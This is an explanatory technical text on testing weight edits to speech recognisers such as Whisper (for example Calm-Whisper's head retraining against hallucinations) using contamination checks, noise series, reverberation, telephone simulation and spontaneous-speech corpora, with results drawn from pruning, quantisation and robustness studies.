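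Lebryk and colleagues tested for a related problem by silencing the numbers in LibriSpeech recordings. Some of the strongest of the 11 models they tested still wrote the missing number in about 30–40% of cases. A model can sometimes guess a number from the words around it, but several models did so less often on new recordings from LibriVox. This suggests they were also responding to the sound of the familiar recordings. It isn't clear how far this applies to Whisper. In one VoxPopuli clip, six of the 11 models left out an audible "Thank you" that the reference transcript had wrongly omitted, while Whisper large-v3 transcribed it.

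Contamination matters less when comparing a model before and after an edit than when comparing rival models, because the base and edited versions had the same original training. But it could still hide damage, because a model that has almost memorised a sentence may keep transcribing it correctly after an edit that would make the model fail on a new sentence of the same difficulty.

Even if no model had ever seen it, this clean set would cover only English read aloud. People reading aloud seldom interrupt one another, trail off or pause for ten seconds to look something up, but an edit to stop Whisper from producing text during silence is most likely to delete real words at those moments.

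### Calm-Whisper

To decide which heads to retrain, Wang and colleagues tested the decoder's self-attention heads, which draw on the tokens already written. They masked one of the 20 head positions at a time and measured the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K. Masking any one of eight heads lowered the rate, and masking head 1 lowered it most, by more than 30%. Masking any of the other 12 raised the rate, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that those heads are robust to noise. That inference is weak because the base model had already produced text for all but about three clips, so the rate could hardly rise.

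They then masked heads in combination, and the effects were not additive. Masking heads 1 and 6 raised WER on test-clean to 5.70%, but also masking head 11 lowered it to 3.57%. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than masking head 1 alone. No one could have predicted either result from the tests on single heads.

Masking heads 1, 6 and 11 gave the lowest hallucination rate of any combination, so Wang and colleagues chose these three for training. The training audio came from AudioSet (YouTube clips), DEMAND (recordings of indoor and outdoor environments), and the music and noise in MUSAN. They excluded clips labelled as human speech. For comparison, they also trained the whole decoder on the same data. An epoch in the table below is one pass through the training data.

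| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K | WER on test-clean | WER on test-other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 masked | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Whole decoder trained for three epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 trained for three epochs | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
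| Heads 1, 6 and 11 trained for five epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

The LibriSpeech results showed that training the whole decoder had destroyed the recogniser, even though this edit had by far the best hallucination result, with about one clip still producing any text. A model that returns an empty transcript for every recording has a WER of exactly 100%, because every reference word counts as a deletion, so this one had probably stopped writing altogether. Masking a fourth head raised WER on test-clean to more than seven times the base model's. Masking three heads and training them for five epochs gave fairly similar hallucination rates, but masking added 1.45 points to WER on test-clean and training added 0.07.

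The clean set was less useful for choosing between three and five epochs. The two scores on test-clean differ by 0.03 points, or about 15 errors in 50,000 words, and a different sample of speakers might well have reversed the order. The hallucination rate was clearly lower after five epochs, at 15.51% compared with 69.79% after three. Training for five epochs also cut the number of clips with hallucinations longer than five tokens from 742 to 91. These longer hallucinations are likely to mislead a reader more than the stray "so" that the base model wrote for 55.2% of the clips.

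Wang and colleagues tuned the edit on UrbanSound8K and test-clean, the same sets on which they reported its success. They chose five epochs because WER began to rise more steeply with further training. The fall in hallucinations is too large for this selection to explain, and the training clips came from other collections. The small rise in WER is less reliable, because they used WER on the test set to decide when to stop training. Choosing the number of epochs on dev-clean and saving test-clean for the final result would have avoided this problem. Aparin and colleagues did something similar with noise, tuning their method on other non-speech recordings and keeping UrbanSound8K for the final test.

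Wang and colleagues wanted a recogniser for industrial settings such as call centres, but they did not test the edited model on telephone calls, speech mixed with noise or spontaneous conversation. They also tested it only in English, although Whisper supports 99 languages.

Results from activation steering show that English scores can miss severe damage in another language. When Aparin and colleagues steered the last encoder layer of the same Whisper model to reduce hallucinations, WER on test-clean rose only from 2.11% to 2.38%, but CER on AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, rose from 10.54% to 39.27%. They attribute part of the damage to the auxiliary network used for steering, which had probably not been trained on Chinese speech.

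## Noisy test sets: adding difficulty in measured steps

A model has wide decision margins on clear speech, and adding noise to the same recordings narrows them. A noise series adds noise at several levels to show how much each model can tolerate before its errors increase.

### Building the series

The test set should use recordings that the base model handles well, since an edit can't cause failures that already exist. But keeping only the recordings that the base model transcribed perfectly would bias the comparison. The base model would have no errors on the clean versions, so every flip there would count against the edited model. Using a whole clean set, or choosing recordings by a third model's scores, avoids this bias.

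The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Pₛ / Pₙ),

where Pₛ is the power of the speech, meaning the average of its squared samples, and Pₙ is the power of the noise. For a chosen SNR, the noise therefore needs a power of Pₛ / 10^(SNR/10). At 5 decibels the divisor is about 3.16, so the noise has about 0.316 of the speech power. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.0100 and a recording of a pub has a power of 0.0016. The noise needs a power of 0.00316, so the evaluator multiplies every noise sample by √(0.00316 / 0.0016), or about 1.41, and adds the result to the speech.

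Pauses make this calculation underestimate the ratio during speech. If nobody speaks for half of a clip, the speech power in the other half is twice the average, so the ratio there is 3 decibels higher than the label. Measuring the power only where there is speech gives a more accurate label. Mixing also makes a clip louder. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), which tests whether recognisers have adapted to popular benchmarks, rescales each altered clip to its original energy so that the clips don't also differ in loudness. Both models need the same mixed files, because new random noise for each run could change the scores by itself.

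### Reading the curves

Cho, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Stride-k Subsampling*, published a full series for two changes meant to make Whisper faster. One discards every second vector before the encoder's transformer layers, and the other discards every second vector after them. Neither is a weight edit, but the comparison works in the same way. Cho and colleagues added white noise to 200 recordings from LibriTTS and compared each altered model with the original at the same noise level. These are the word error rates for Whisper large-v3:

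| Noise level | Original model | Half the vectors discarded after the encoder | Half the vectors discarded before the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.21% | 4.23% | 4.75% |
| 20 dB | 4.38% | 4.46% | 5.64% |
| 10 dB | 5.04% | 5.26% | 10.16% |
| 5 dB | 7.32% | 8.04% | 18.51% |
| 0 dB | 15.34% | 16.19% | 39.91% |

Discarding vectors after the encoder keeps the gap below one point at every noise level. Discarding them before the encoder produces a gap of about half a point on clean speech, which many evaluators would accept, but almost 25 points at 0 decibels. A roughly constant gap suggests that the change does no special harm in noise, while a widening gap suggests that it has made the model less tolerant of noise.

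However, the gap in percentage points can widen with noise even when an edit's relative effect stays the same. An edit that caused 10% more errors at every noise level would add 0.42 points on clean speech and 1.53 points at 0 decibels. The evaluator should therefore also check the ratio of the edited model's error rate to the original's. With vectors discarded before the encoder, the model made 13% more errors than the original on clean speech and 160% more at 0 decibels, so the damage grew by both measures.

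The curves can also be read horizontally. At 10 decibels this altered model has a WER of 10.16%. By linear interpolation, the original reaches that error rate at about 3 decibels, so the change reduces noise tolerance by about 7 decibels. This figure is often easier to apply than a gap in WER, because an engineer can compare it with the noise levels in a car or a call centre.

The result at any single noise level is less reliable. When Cho and colleagues made the same change to Whisper-small, the gap was nearly the same at 20 and 10 decibels (11.96 and 12.02 points), then jumped to 35.65 points at 5 decibels. With only 200 recordings, a few outputs that repeat a phrase over and over could cause such a jump.

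At some noise level both models fail, and the test no longer usefully measures the effect of the edit. WER can be especially misleading there, because a model that returns nothing scores 100%, while one that writes fluent nonsense might score 150%. An edit that deletes all speech in heavy noise could therefore look like an improvement, unless deletions and insertions are counted separately. Sometimes the base model fails throughout the series. *Listen Like a Teacher* (Tripathi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) reported a WER of 213% for the original Whisper-small on clean Arabic speech and 260% at −10 decibels. A score that high on clean speech may come from a faulty set-up, such as the wrong language setting, and can't serve as a baseline for noise tolerance.

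### Noise, rooms and telephones

White noise has equal power at every frequency and is easy to reproduce, but people rarely encounter it. Traffic noise has more of its power at low frequencies, and pub noise rises and falls. Background speech poses a different problem because the recogniser has to separate the speaker's words from other people's. An edit that makes Whisper more likely to ignore sounds could help it leave out a stranger at the next table, but it could also make it leave out the speaker. Testing with white noise would not show either effect.

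*Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026) compared the effects of white noise, environmental noise and background speech on recognisers for Indian languages. For all three, errors fell steadily as the SNR rose. Whisper-based models handled background speech better than models based on the Conformer, another common architecture. An edit could reduce that advantage without affecting the scores in white noise.

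Reverberation is sound that reflects off walls and reaches the microphone late. To simulate it, the evaluator convolves a clean recording with a room impulse response, which captures how a room responds to a very short sound. The usual measure of difficulty is RT60, the time the sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* sorts measured responses by RT60 into ranges of 0.2–0.4, 0.45–0.7 and 0.85–1.3 seconds. In its tests, noise at 10 decibels had little effect on overall WER, but strong reverberation raised WER for some models. An evaluator who tested only at that noise level might therefore apply too little stress to find side effects.

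Traditional telephone lines carry frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, whereas Whisper's input extends to 8,000. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above the telephone range. An evaluator can imitate a call by filtering the recording, passing it through a telephone codec (software that compresses speech for transmission) and converting it back to Whisper's sampling rate. *Factors affecting ASR performance* found that the codec for GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, consistently made recognition worse. Using fewer bits per audio sample did little harm at 10 to 12 bits but a great deal at 8 or fewer, so a test series that stopped at 10 would have missed the drop in performance.

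Ready-made benchmarks save some of this work. The Aurora framework of 2000 tested recognisers in noise, and the REVERB challenge tested them on reverberant speech. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) is a more recent benchmark for the robustness of speech recognition. A public benchmark makes results easier to compare, but the evaluator still has to check that the edit was not tuned on the benchmark's noise recordings.

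### Typing errors, rewording and irrelevant context

Text has no signal-to-noise ratio, but evaluators can still add difficulty in steps. A program can add typing errors to 5%, 10% and 20% of the words in each question, leaving intact any name or number needed to answer it. Evaluators can also put an unrelated passage of 50, 500 or 5,000 words before the question. Rewording has no natural scale, so they can write several versions of each question and count how many the model still answers correctly.

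These changes can affect how a computed edit behaves because they alter the keys that reach the edited matrix. ROME takes its key at the last token of a name, and a misspelling can split the name into different tokens. A misspelled "Space Needle" may therefore fail to trigger the edit, while a misspelled name that has nothing to do with Seattle may trigger it more strongly than the correct spelling would. Misspelling or rewording the edited fact tests generalisation. To look for side effects, the evaluator has to misspell or reword questions that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

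### Pruned image classifiers

Research on image classifiers gave early evidence that a model with altered weights can do well on clean data but fail sooner on corrupted data. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and removed up to 90% of the weights during training. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the test photographs at five severities. The table gives the share of images the networks classified correctly, averaged over the severities.

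| Test images | No pruning | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% |
| Changed contrast | 42.30% | 41.34% | 38.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 4 points on the original photographs and 17 points under impulse noise. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. Images with changed contrast were just as hard for the unpruned networks as images with impulse noise, but pruning lowered accuracy on them by only about 4 points. An evaluator who stress-tested only with contrast would have found almost no loss beyond that seen on the original photographs.

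Hooker and colleagues also collected the ImageNet photographs on which the pruned networks usually gave a different answer from the unpruned ones. The unpruned networks were right on only 39.81% of the images affected by 90% pruning, compared with 76.75% of all the photographs, so the changes were concentrated on hard images. Some of those images had no clear answer. Volunteers judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images in their sample and 8.90% of the others.

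The pruned and unpruned networks in that study came from separate training runs. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) came closer to a before-and-after comparison by repeatedly pruning and retraining one trained network. They measured its "prune potential", the largest share of weights they could remove without raising the error rate by more than 0.5 percentage points.

On ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the prune potential was 98.0% for both VGG16 and WRN16-8, two network designs. Averaged over corrupted images, it fell to 80.9% for VGG16 but only to 95.7% for WRN16-8. The clean test could not have shown which network's prune potential would fall more. For a smaller network, ResNet20, it fell from 84.9% to 66.7%. In a separate test with increasing random noise, ResNet20's prune potential dropped to zero, although people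 could still recognise the pictures. Part of that drop may be because a margin of half a point is arguably stricter once noise has raised the error rate. Liebenwein and colleagues tried other margins and found the same trends.

When Liebenwein and colleagues added nine of the corruptions to the training images, accuracy on the other corruptions held up more steadily as they removed weights. For some of those other corruptions, however, the prune potential could still be much lower than on ordinary images, or vary widely between runs. The training and test corruptions also came from the same four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and the researchers suspect that unfamiliar kinds would do more damage.

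### Compressed speech and language models

Results for speech are more mixed. In *Pruning as Regularization*, Irigoyen, Söhler and Kirkedal (2025) pruned Whisper-small one part at a time, setting the smallest weights in that part to zero without retraining.

| Part of Whisper-small pruned | WER on test-clean | WER on test-other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45% | 11.64% |
| 10% of the biases | 4.01% | 19.17% |
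| 40% of the decoder's feed-forward weights | 32.24% | 52.63% |
| 50% of the decoder's self-attention weights | 3.29% | 9.26% |

Biases are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. Removing a tenth of them raised WER by 0.56 points on test-clean and 7.53 on test-other, so testing only on the clean set would have made a harmful change look minor. Removing half of the decoder's self-attention weights, by contrast, lowered WER on both sets. It also lowered WER from 20.99% to 18.45% on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' own recordings, and from 6.43% to 5.79% on the conference talks in TED-LIUM.

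The gains on those two collections are stronger evidence than the gain on test-other, where Irigoyen and colleagues had compared many pruning levels. Removing weights doesn't always make a recogniser fragile. The large loss on test-other from pruning the biases may also have causes other than noise.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often does less harm than heavy pruning. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, 8-bit storage significantly changed relative accuracy in 119 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, compared with 637 for 90% pruning. *Quantizing Whisper* (Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal, 2025) found that one 8-bit method made Whisper-small 57% smaller and slightly lowered its WER on LibriSpeech. Two smaller Whisper models lost more accuracy at lower bit-widths. *Quantization for OpenAI's Whisper Models* (Andreyev, 2025) also concluded that storing Whisper's weights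 in 4, 5 or 8 bits preserved accuracy. The tests used only LibriSpeech, so this conclusion may not hold for noisy calls.

Averages can also hide failures on individual recordings. *Efficiency-Performance Trade-offs in Neural Speaker Diarization via Structured Pruning and Low-Bit Quantization* (2026) examined a model that works out who spoke when. Storing the pruned model in 8 bits raised the median error only modestly, but the error rose much more on a few recordings. At each noise level, an evaluator should therefore look at the spread of changes across recordings as well as the overall WER.

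*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that quantised language models for writing code usually withstood noise added to their weights better than the originals did. This suggests that quantised models can tolerate further small changes to their weights. The experiment didn't add noise to the prompts, so it doesn't show how the models handle a misspelled request.

Pruning and quantisation usually change far more of a model than a weight edit does. These studies show that a clean test set can miss damage that appears on noisy inputs, but an engineer can't use them to estimate how often a three-head edit or a rank-one update would cause such damage.

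### What added noise leaves out

People in noisy places raise their voices, lengthen their vowels and speak at a higher pitch, which is called the Lombard effect. A recording of a calm audiobook reader mixed with pub noise has none of these changes. It may be harder to recognise than a real recording made at the same distance, because a real speaker would talk over the noise, or easier, because the recogniser was trained on more calm speech than shouting. The series still gives a fair comparison of two models on identical files, but its decibel levels can't be converted directly into error rates in a real pub.

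Adding noise to a recording also doesn't reproduce a real channel, which is everything between the speaker's mouth and the recogniser. A phone may adjust the volume, suppress noise and lose parts of the signal. This processing can help one model and hurt another. *Lightweight Front-end Enhancement for Robust ASR via Frame Resampling and Sub-Band Pruning* (2025) tested a program that cleans up audio on CHiME-4, which includes speech recorded in noisy places. The program lowered the WER of Whisper's smallest model from 35.03% to 32.97% but raised that of the large model from 6.69% to 7.56%. Recordings like these include the speaker's reaction to the noise, while added noise lets the evaluator vary the noise level and keep everything else the same, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

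An edited model can also score well on a noise series because it learned the test noise during training. Tripathi and colleagues trained and tested their altered Whisper-small with noise from the same collection, DEMAND, so its lower error rates may not fully carry over to other noise. *Calm-Whisper* also used DEMAND for training, so that collection is a poor choice for testing its edit.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, separated tuning data from test data more carefully. Their method changes activations, not weights, but the same design would suit a weight edit. They tuned it on 1,200 clips from ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and tested it on the other 800 and on two other collections, UrbanSound8K and FSD50K. For speech, they tuned on LibriSpeech's development recordings and saved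 the test sets for the final scores. All three noise collections draw on Freesound, a public website for sharing recordings, so anyone who copies this design should check that no recording appears in more than one.

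## Spontaneous test sets: speech and text nobody scripted

People who speak without a script hesitate, abandon sentences and talk over one another. Mixing pub noise into an audiobook makes the words harder to hear but adds none of these features, because the speaker is still reading a finished text. A recogniser can therefore do well on a noise series even if an edit has changed how it handles unscripted speech.

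### What unscripted speech contains

*Kid-Whisper* (Attia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how Whisper handles children's speech. In one recording, a child says "and it is pretty much into m", breaks off, tries "turned into", and starts again with "it is pretty much turned into a magnet". Whisper's medium-sized English model transcribed only "and it is pretty much turned into a magnet". A version trained on children's speech kept the false start and made one mistake, transcribing "m" as "ma".

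The reference transcript has 17 words, including the false start, so the tidy output has eight deletions and a WER of 47%, while the faithful one has a WER of 6%. Against a reference without the false start, the tidy output would score 0% and the faithful one 89%. An edit that makes Whisper tidy speech slightly more or less can therefore raise or lower WER, depending on the transcriber's conventions. Filled pauses such as "um" affect WER less, because Whisper's normaliser removes them before scoring.

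The main risk of an edit like the one in *Calm-Whisper* is in speech with long pauses, quiet voices and one-word answers. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of speech from people with dementia, found that unedited Whisper returned no text when a speaker's voice was low and invented text when it failed to recognize what the speaker said. An edit that reduced the invented text could also make Whisper leave out more of the quiet speech.

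An edit that stops a recogniser from repeating itself might also shorten a speaker's real "no, no, no". An edit tuned on a single language might make the recogniser handle switches between languages badly. According to Zolkepli, a single sentence in Malaysia routinely moves between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) points out that when people talk at once, recognisers tend to transcribe only one of them. An edit that changed which speaker the model transcribed could change WER a lot without making recognition better or worse.

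### Corpora to choose from

These five corpora are common choices. The sizes are approximate and cover the whole corpus; the test portions usually last only a few hours.

| Corpus | Recordings | Size | Transcripts | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings, through headsets and distant microphones | 100 hours | Include hesitations and broken-off words | Creative Commons, commercial use allowed |
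| Earnings-22 | Companies' earnings calls, in English with many accents | 119 hours | Professional, with punctuation | Creative Commons, commercial use allowed |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties in people's homes | 50 hours | Mark laughter and inaudible stretches | Free to download |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations between strangers | 260 hours | Include hesitations and broken-off words | From the Linguistic Data Consortium, usually for a fee |
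| TED-LIUM 3 | Conference talks | 450 hours | Based on the talks' captions | Creative Commons, non-commercial only |

Some of these recordings are less spontaneous than they seem. In many of the AMI meetings, volunteers played members of a design team, and Switchboard's callers received a topic to discuss. They had no lines to read, so the speech is unscripted, but the situations were artificial. Executives on earnings calls often read out a prepared statement before taking questions, so an evaluator can learn more by scoring the two parts separately. TED talks fall between read and spontaneous speech because the speakers have rehearsed and nobody interrupts them.

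Not every set in the CHiME series contains spontaneous speech, despite the shared name. CHiME-4, an earlier set, consists largely of people reading newspaper sentences in places such as buses and cafés, so it suits a test of real noise but not of spontaneous speech.

### How often each corpus exposes one fault

Whisper hallucinates much more often on some corpora than on others. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven sources and kept the clips where the model repeated a token at least six times in a row or wrote words where a separate voice activity detector found no speech. A mismatch with the reference transcript did not count, because that would have included ordinary recognition errors.

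| Source | Material | Clips kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips of all kinds of sound | 4,376 | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings, distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Earnings calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio, unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
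| People's Speech, clean part | Curated read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

AudioSet is a collection of web audio not trimmed to speech, and many of its clips contain only music, engines or animals. Whisper outputs words for most recordings without speech, so the 54.70% is probably close to the share of clips in which the detector found no speech. The figure does not mean that Whisper fails on half of all speech recordings.

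Among the speech corpora, AMI still produced 235 failures and the clean part of People's Speech produced one. An evaluator who tested 1,000 clips from AMI would expect about 29 failures, enough to see whether an edit had removed most of them. With 1,000 clips from VoxPopuli, they would expect one failure or none and could easily conclude there was nothing to fix. The last three sources had too few failures to rank reliably.

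Neither sign would detect a single invented sentence after real speech, so the true rates are probably higher. The signs also wouldn't detect an edited model deleting real words, so the yields only show where the base model writes too much. But weak evidence for speech contributes to both problems, so AMI is a sensible place to look for either.

### Why cutting recordings to speech hides failures

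GigaSpeech and AudioSet both draw on YouTube, but their yields differ by a factor of more than 100. People who prepare a speech corpus usually keep only the stretches where somebody is speaking, which removes the pauses, music and room tone over which Whisper invents text.

Cutting the audio into segments can also hide deletions. If the segmentation missed a quiet remark, neither the test audio nor the reference contains it, so an edit that makes the recogniser ignore such remarks does not raise WER.

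Whole recordings include these moments. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of Whisper's transcripts of 16 complete conversations. In one, where a woman was describing her mother's death, Whisper added the German for "My wife, whom I loved so much". Another transcript ended with a subtitle credit.

An evaluator can run both models on whole recordings, then count the words each model writes during pauses and the words it omits just before or after them. The software may pass text from one 30-second window to the next, so this setting must also match between the two models. The evaluator can also insert pauses of known length into clean speech, which gives more control. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) similarly combined speech with non-speech sounds to see how they affected the hallucination rate.

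### Clips chosen because a model failed

Mined clips are convenient because the model that produced them fails on every one, but this makes them an unfair test of any other model. Zolkepli compared Whisper large-v3 with the turbo version, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, by how often each looped, repeating the same text over and over. On FLEURS, a set of read sentences in many languages, turbo looped on 4.7% of clips and large-v3 on 0.9%. On clips mined because large-v3 had looped on them, turbo looped on only 17.2%, which made it look far less prone to looping than large-v3.

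A similar problem affects ImageNet-A, a set of photographs its creators chose because the image classifier ResNet-50 got them wrong. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on this set. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A, so the set was hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker models.

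The same bias affects comparisons of a model before and after an edit. The base model fails on every clip mined from its own failures, so the edited model can only match it or do better. Even a matched random edit would probably repair some clips, because the base model failed them only narrowly. Mined clips can show how much of a fault an edit repairs, preferably with a random edit as a baseline, but they can't reveal regressions.

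### Speakers with aphasia

A general test set may include very few of the people an error affects most. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023 on interviews from AphasiaBank. This research collection includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. The researchers split the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice. Invented text often changed between runs, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the reference transcript, then checked those segments by hand.

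They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, with a rate of 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The real rates were probably higher, because this method missed hallucinations that came out the same both times. The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful, for example because they added violence or a made-up illness. In a milder case, a speaker retelling a fairy tale said "Cinderella danced with the prince and", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

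Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses were partly responsible. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group. But among the speakers with aphasia, this share was nearly the same in segments with hallucinations (42.4%) and without (40.6%). In the researchers' regression, a 26-point increase in this share raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Pauses seem to matter, but they don't explain most individual failures.

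An overall score might not show whether an edit has helped these speakers or made the model delete the words around their pauses. If people with aphasia contributed 2% of the words in a test set, a rise of 10 points in their WER would add only 0.2 points to the overall WER. Evaluators should therefore score such groups separately.

The rates from 2023 no longer describe current systems. By December of that year, OpenAI had updated its service, and only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcripts that produced no harmful hallucinations on the same recordings, although 10 of its transcripts contained repeated text. Its developers removed the repetitions by discarding tokens shorter than 50 milliseconds.

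Later work also casts doubt on whether the problem was specific to OpenAI. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, but they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on random samples instead. On AMI, it classed 10.1% of large-v3's transcripts as hallucinations, compared with 46.2% for the large version of Meta's SeamlessM4T. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) tested Dutch speech recognition for clinical use with older adults and likewise found that very high error rates were not limited to a few types of model.

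### Whether noise tests predict natural failures

A noise series is much easier to make than a spontaneous set, but results from Atwany and colleagues suggest that scores on the first often don't predict scores on the second. The table shows word error rates for three of their models.

| Model | LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech with noise | AMI meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 23.4% |
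| Qwen2-Audio | 2.0% | 2.3% | 35.7% |
| HuBERT, tuned on LibriSpeech | 2.2% | 3.6% | 44.4% |

Qwen2-Audio made slightly fewer errors than Whisper on LibriSpeech, with or without noise, but its WER on meetings was 12 points higher. Whisper's hallucination rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.4% with noise, but reached 10.1% on meetings. The noise was mild, and harsher noise might have separated the models better. The hallucination rates are also less certain than the error rates, because GPT-4o mini classified which transcripts were hallucinations. Its labels matched a human judge's 60% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time.

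Taori and colleagues studied this question for images, using 204 classifiers and 213 test conditions. Better classifiers tend to score higher on every test, so the researchers first removed this effect. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on a set that differs from it. From standard models they estimated β(x), the accuracy to expect on the second set from a model with accuracy x on the first. A model's effective robustness is then

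ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

For a base model f and an edited model f′, the change in effective robustness is

ρ(f′) − ρ(f) = [acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)] − [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))].

If an edit leaves the clean score unchanged, the second bracket is zero, and any loss on the stress set is a loss of robustness. If the clean score also falls, part of the loss on the stress set is expected from a slightly worse model.

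Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the replica of ImageNet's test set. In a linear fit, one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Some corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted natural failures better than others, but none predicted them consistently.

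At about the same time, Djolonga and colleagues compared 40 models and reached similar conclusions, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on artificially altered images did help with one natural change, from photographs to paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Taori and colleagues confirmed this, measuring a gain of 11.2 points in effective robustness. Robustness to artificial changes therefore sometimes comes with robustness to natural ones, but an evaluator can't assume that it will. All these studies compared separately trained models. A base model and its edited version have far more in common, so a noise series might predict the differences between them better.

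### Scripted and spontaneous child speech

A spontaneous set can't replace a scripted one either. Attia and colleagues trained Whisper on MyST, a collection of conversations between children and a virtual science tutor. They tested it on MyST, on scripted and spontaneous recordings from CSLU Kids, and on LibriSpeech. They used ordinary fine-tuning, which changes much more of a model than a typical weight edit. The table gives WER for the medium-sized English model.

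| Training | MyST | CSLU scripted | CSLU spontaneous | LibriSpeech test-clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.23% | 18.57% | 31.85% | 3.02% |
| MyST | 8.91% | 47.94% | 25.56% | 3.95% |
| MyST and CSLU scripted | 8.85% | 2.38% | 16.53% | 3.52% |

Training on MyST alone improved results on both kinds of spontaneous child speech and raised the error rate on test-clean by less than one point. An evaluator with only those three sets would have missed the 29-point rise on scripted child speech. Attia and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of context, because the scripts include single words and strings of digits. Adding scripted recordings to the training data fixed the problem, but the 2.38% error rate probably makes the model look better than it is, since the children in the training and test recordings read from the same list of 319 prompts.

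Another approach is to merge two trained models by combining their weights. *Selective Attention Merging for low resource tasks* (2025) merged versions of Whisper trained on LibriSpeech with versions trained on MyST. At best, merging gave a 14% relative reduction in WER, using only one hour of MyST. A merged model needs tests on both kinds of speech because it may lose some of what either original model learned.

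### Prompts from real users

For language models, the equivalent of a recorded meeting is a log of real conversations. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public collections, each with about a million conversations between people and chatbots. The prompts contain misspellings, pasted documents, missing context and several requests at once. Typing errors added by a program may be a poor substitute for real ones. Belinkov and Bisk, cited by Taori and colleagues, found that robustness to artificial changes in words carried over only partly to natural ones.

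Very few users mention any particular fact, so a random sample of prompts mainly tests for broad damage. Ranking the prompts by u·k helps find those that a rank-one edit might disturb. Most prompts have no single right answer, so somebody has to compare the original and edited models' free-form replies, which can be long.

### The costs of spontaneous sets

Reference transcripts are less reliable for spontaneous speech. In MyST, Attia and colleagues found some transcripts that belonged to a different recording. They removed every file on which Whisper's large model had a WER above 50%, along with files of one or two words. This cut the model's WER on the test portion from 26.2% to 14.2%. But the filter would also remove files with correct transcripts if Whisper made many errors on them. In a test of an edit, it would discard many of the recordings that the edit was supposed to fix. It's safer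 to have people listen to the recordings on which the base and edited models differ most.

Privacy limits which recordings people can share. Access to AphasiaBank requires membership, so Zolkepli left its 187 clips out of a public release of difficult recordings. A company's own calls may represent its customers better than any public corpus, but they contain names, account numbers and medical details. Replacing these with silence or a beep protects the callers but adds non-speech audio that could cause a hallucination.

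When an edit does more damage on AMI than on LibriSpeech, the cause could be overlap, vocabulary, accent or distance from the microphone. AMI includes headset and distant-microphone recordings of the same meetings, which partly separates these causes. The words and speakers are identical, so a difference between the two versions must come from the sound that reached the microphones. To check the effect of overlap, evaluators can mark the passages where people talk at once and score them separately.

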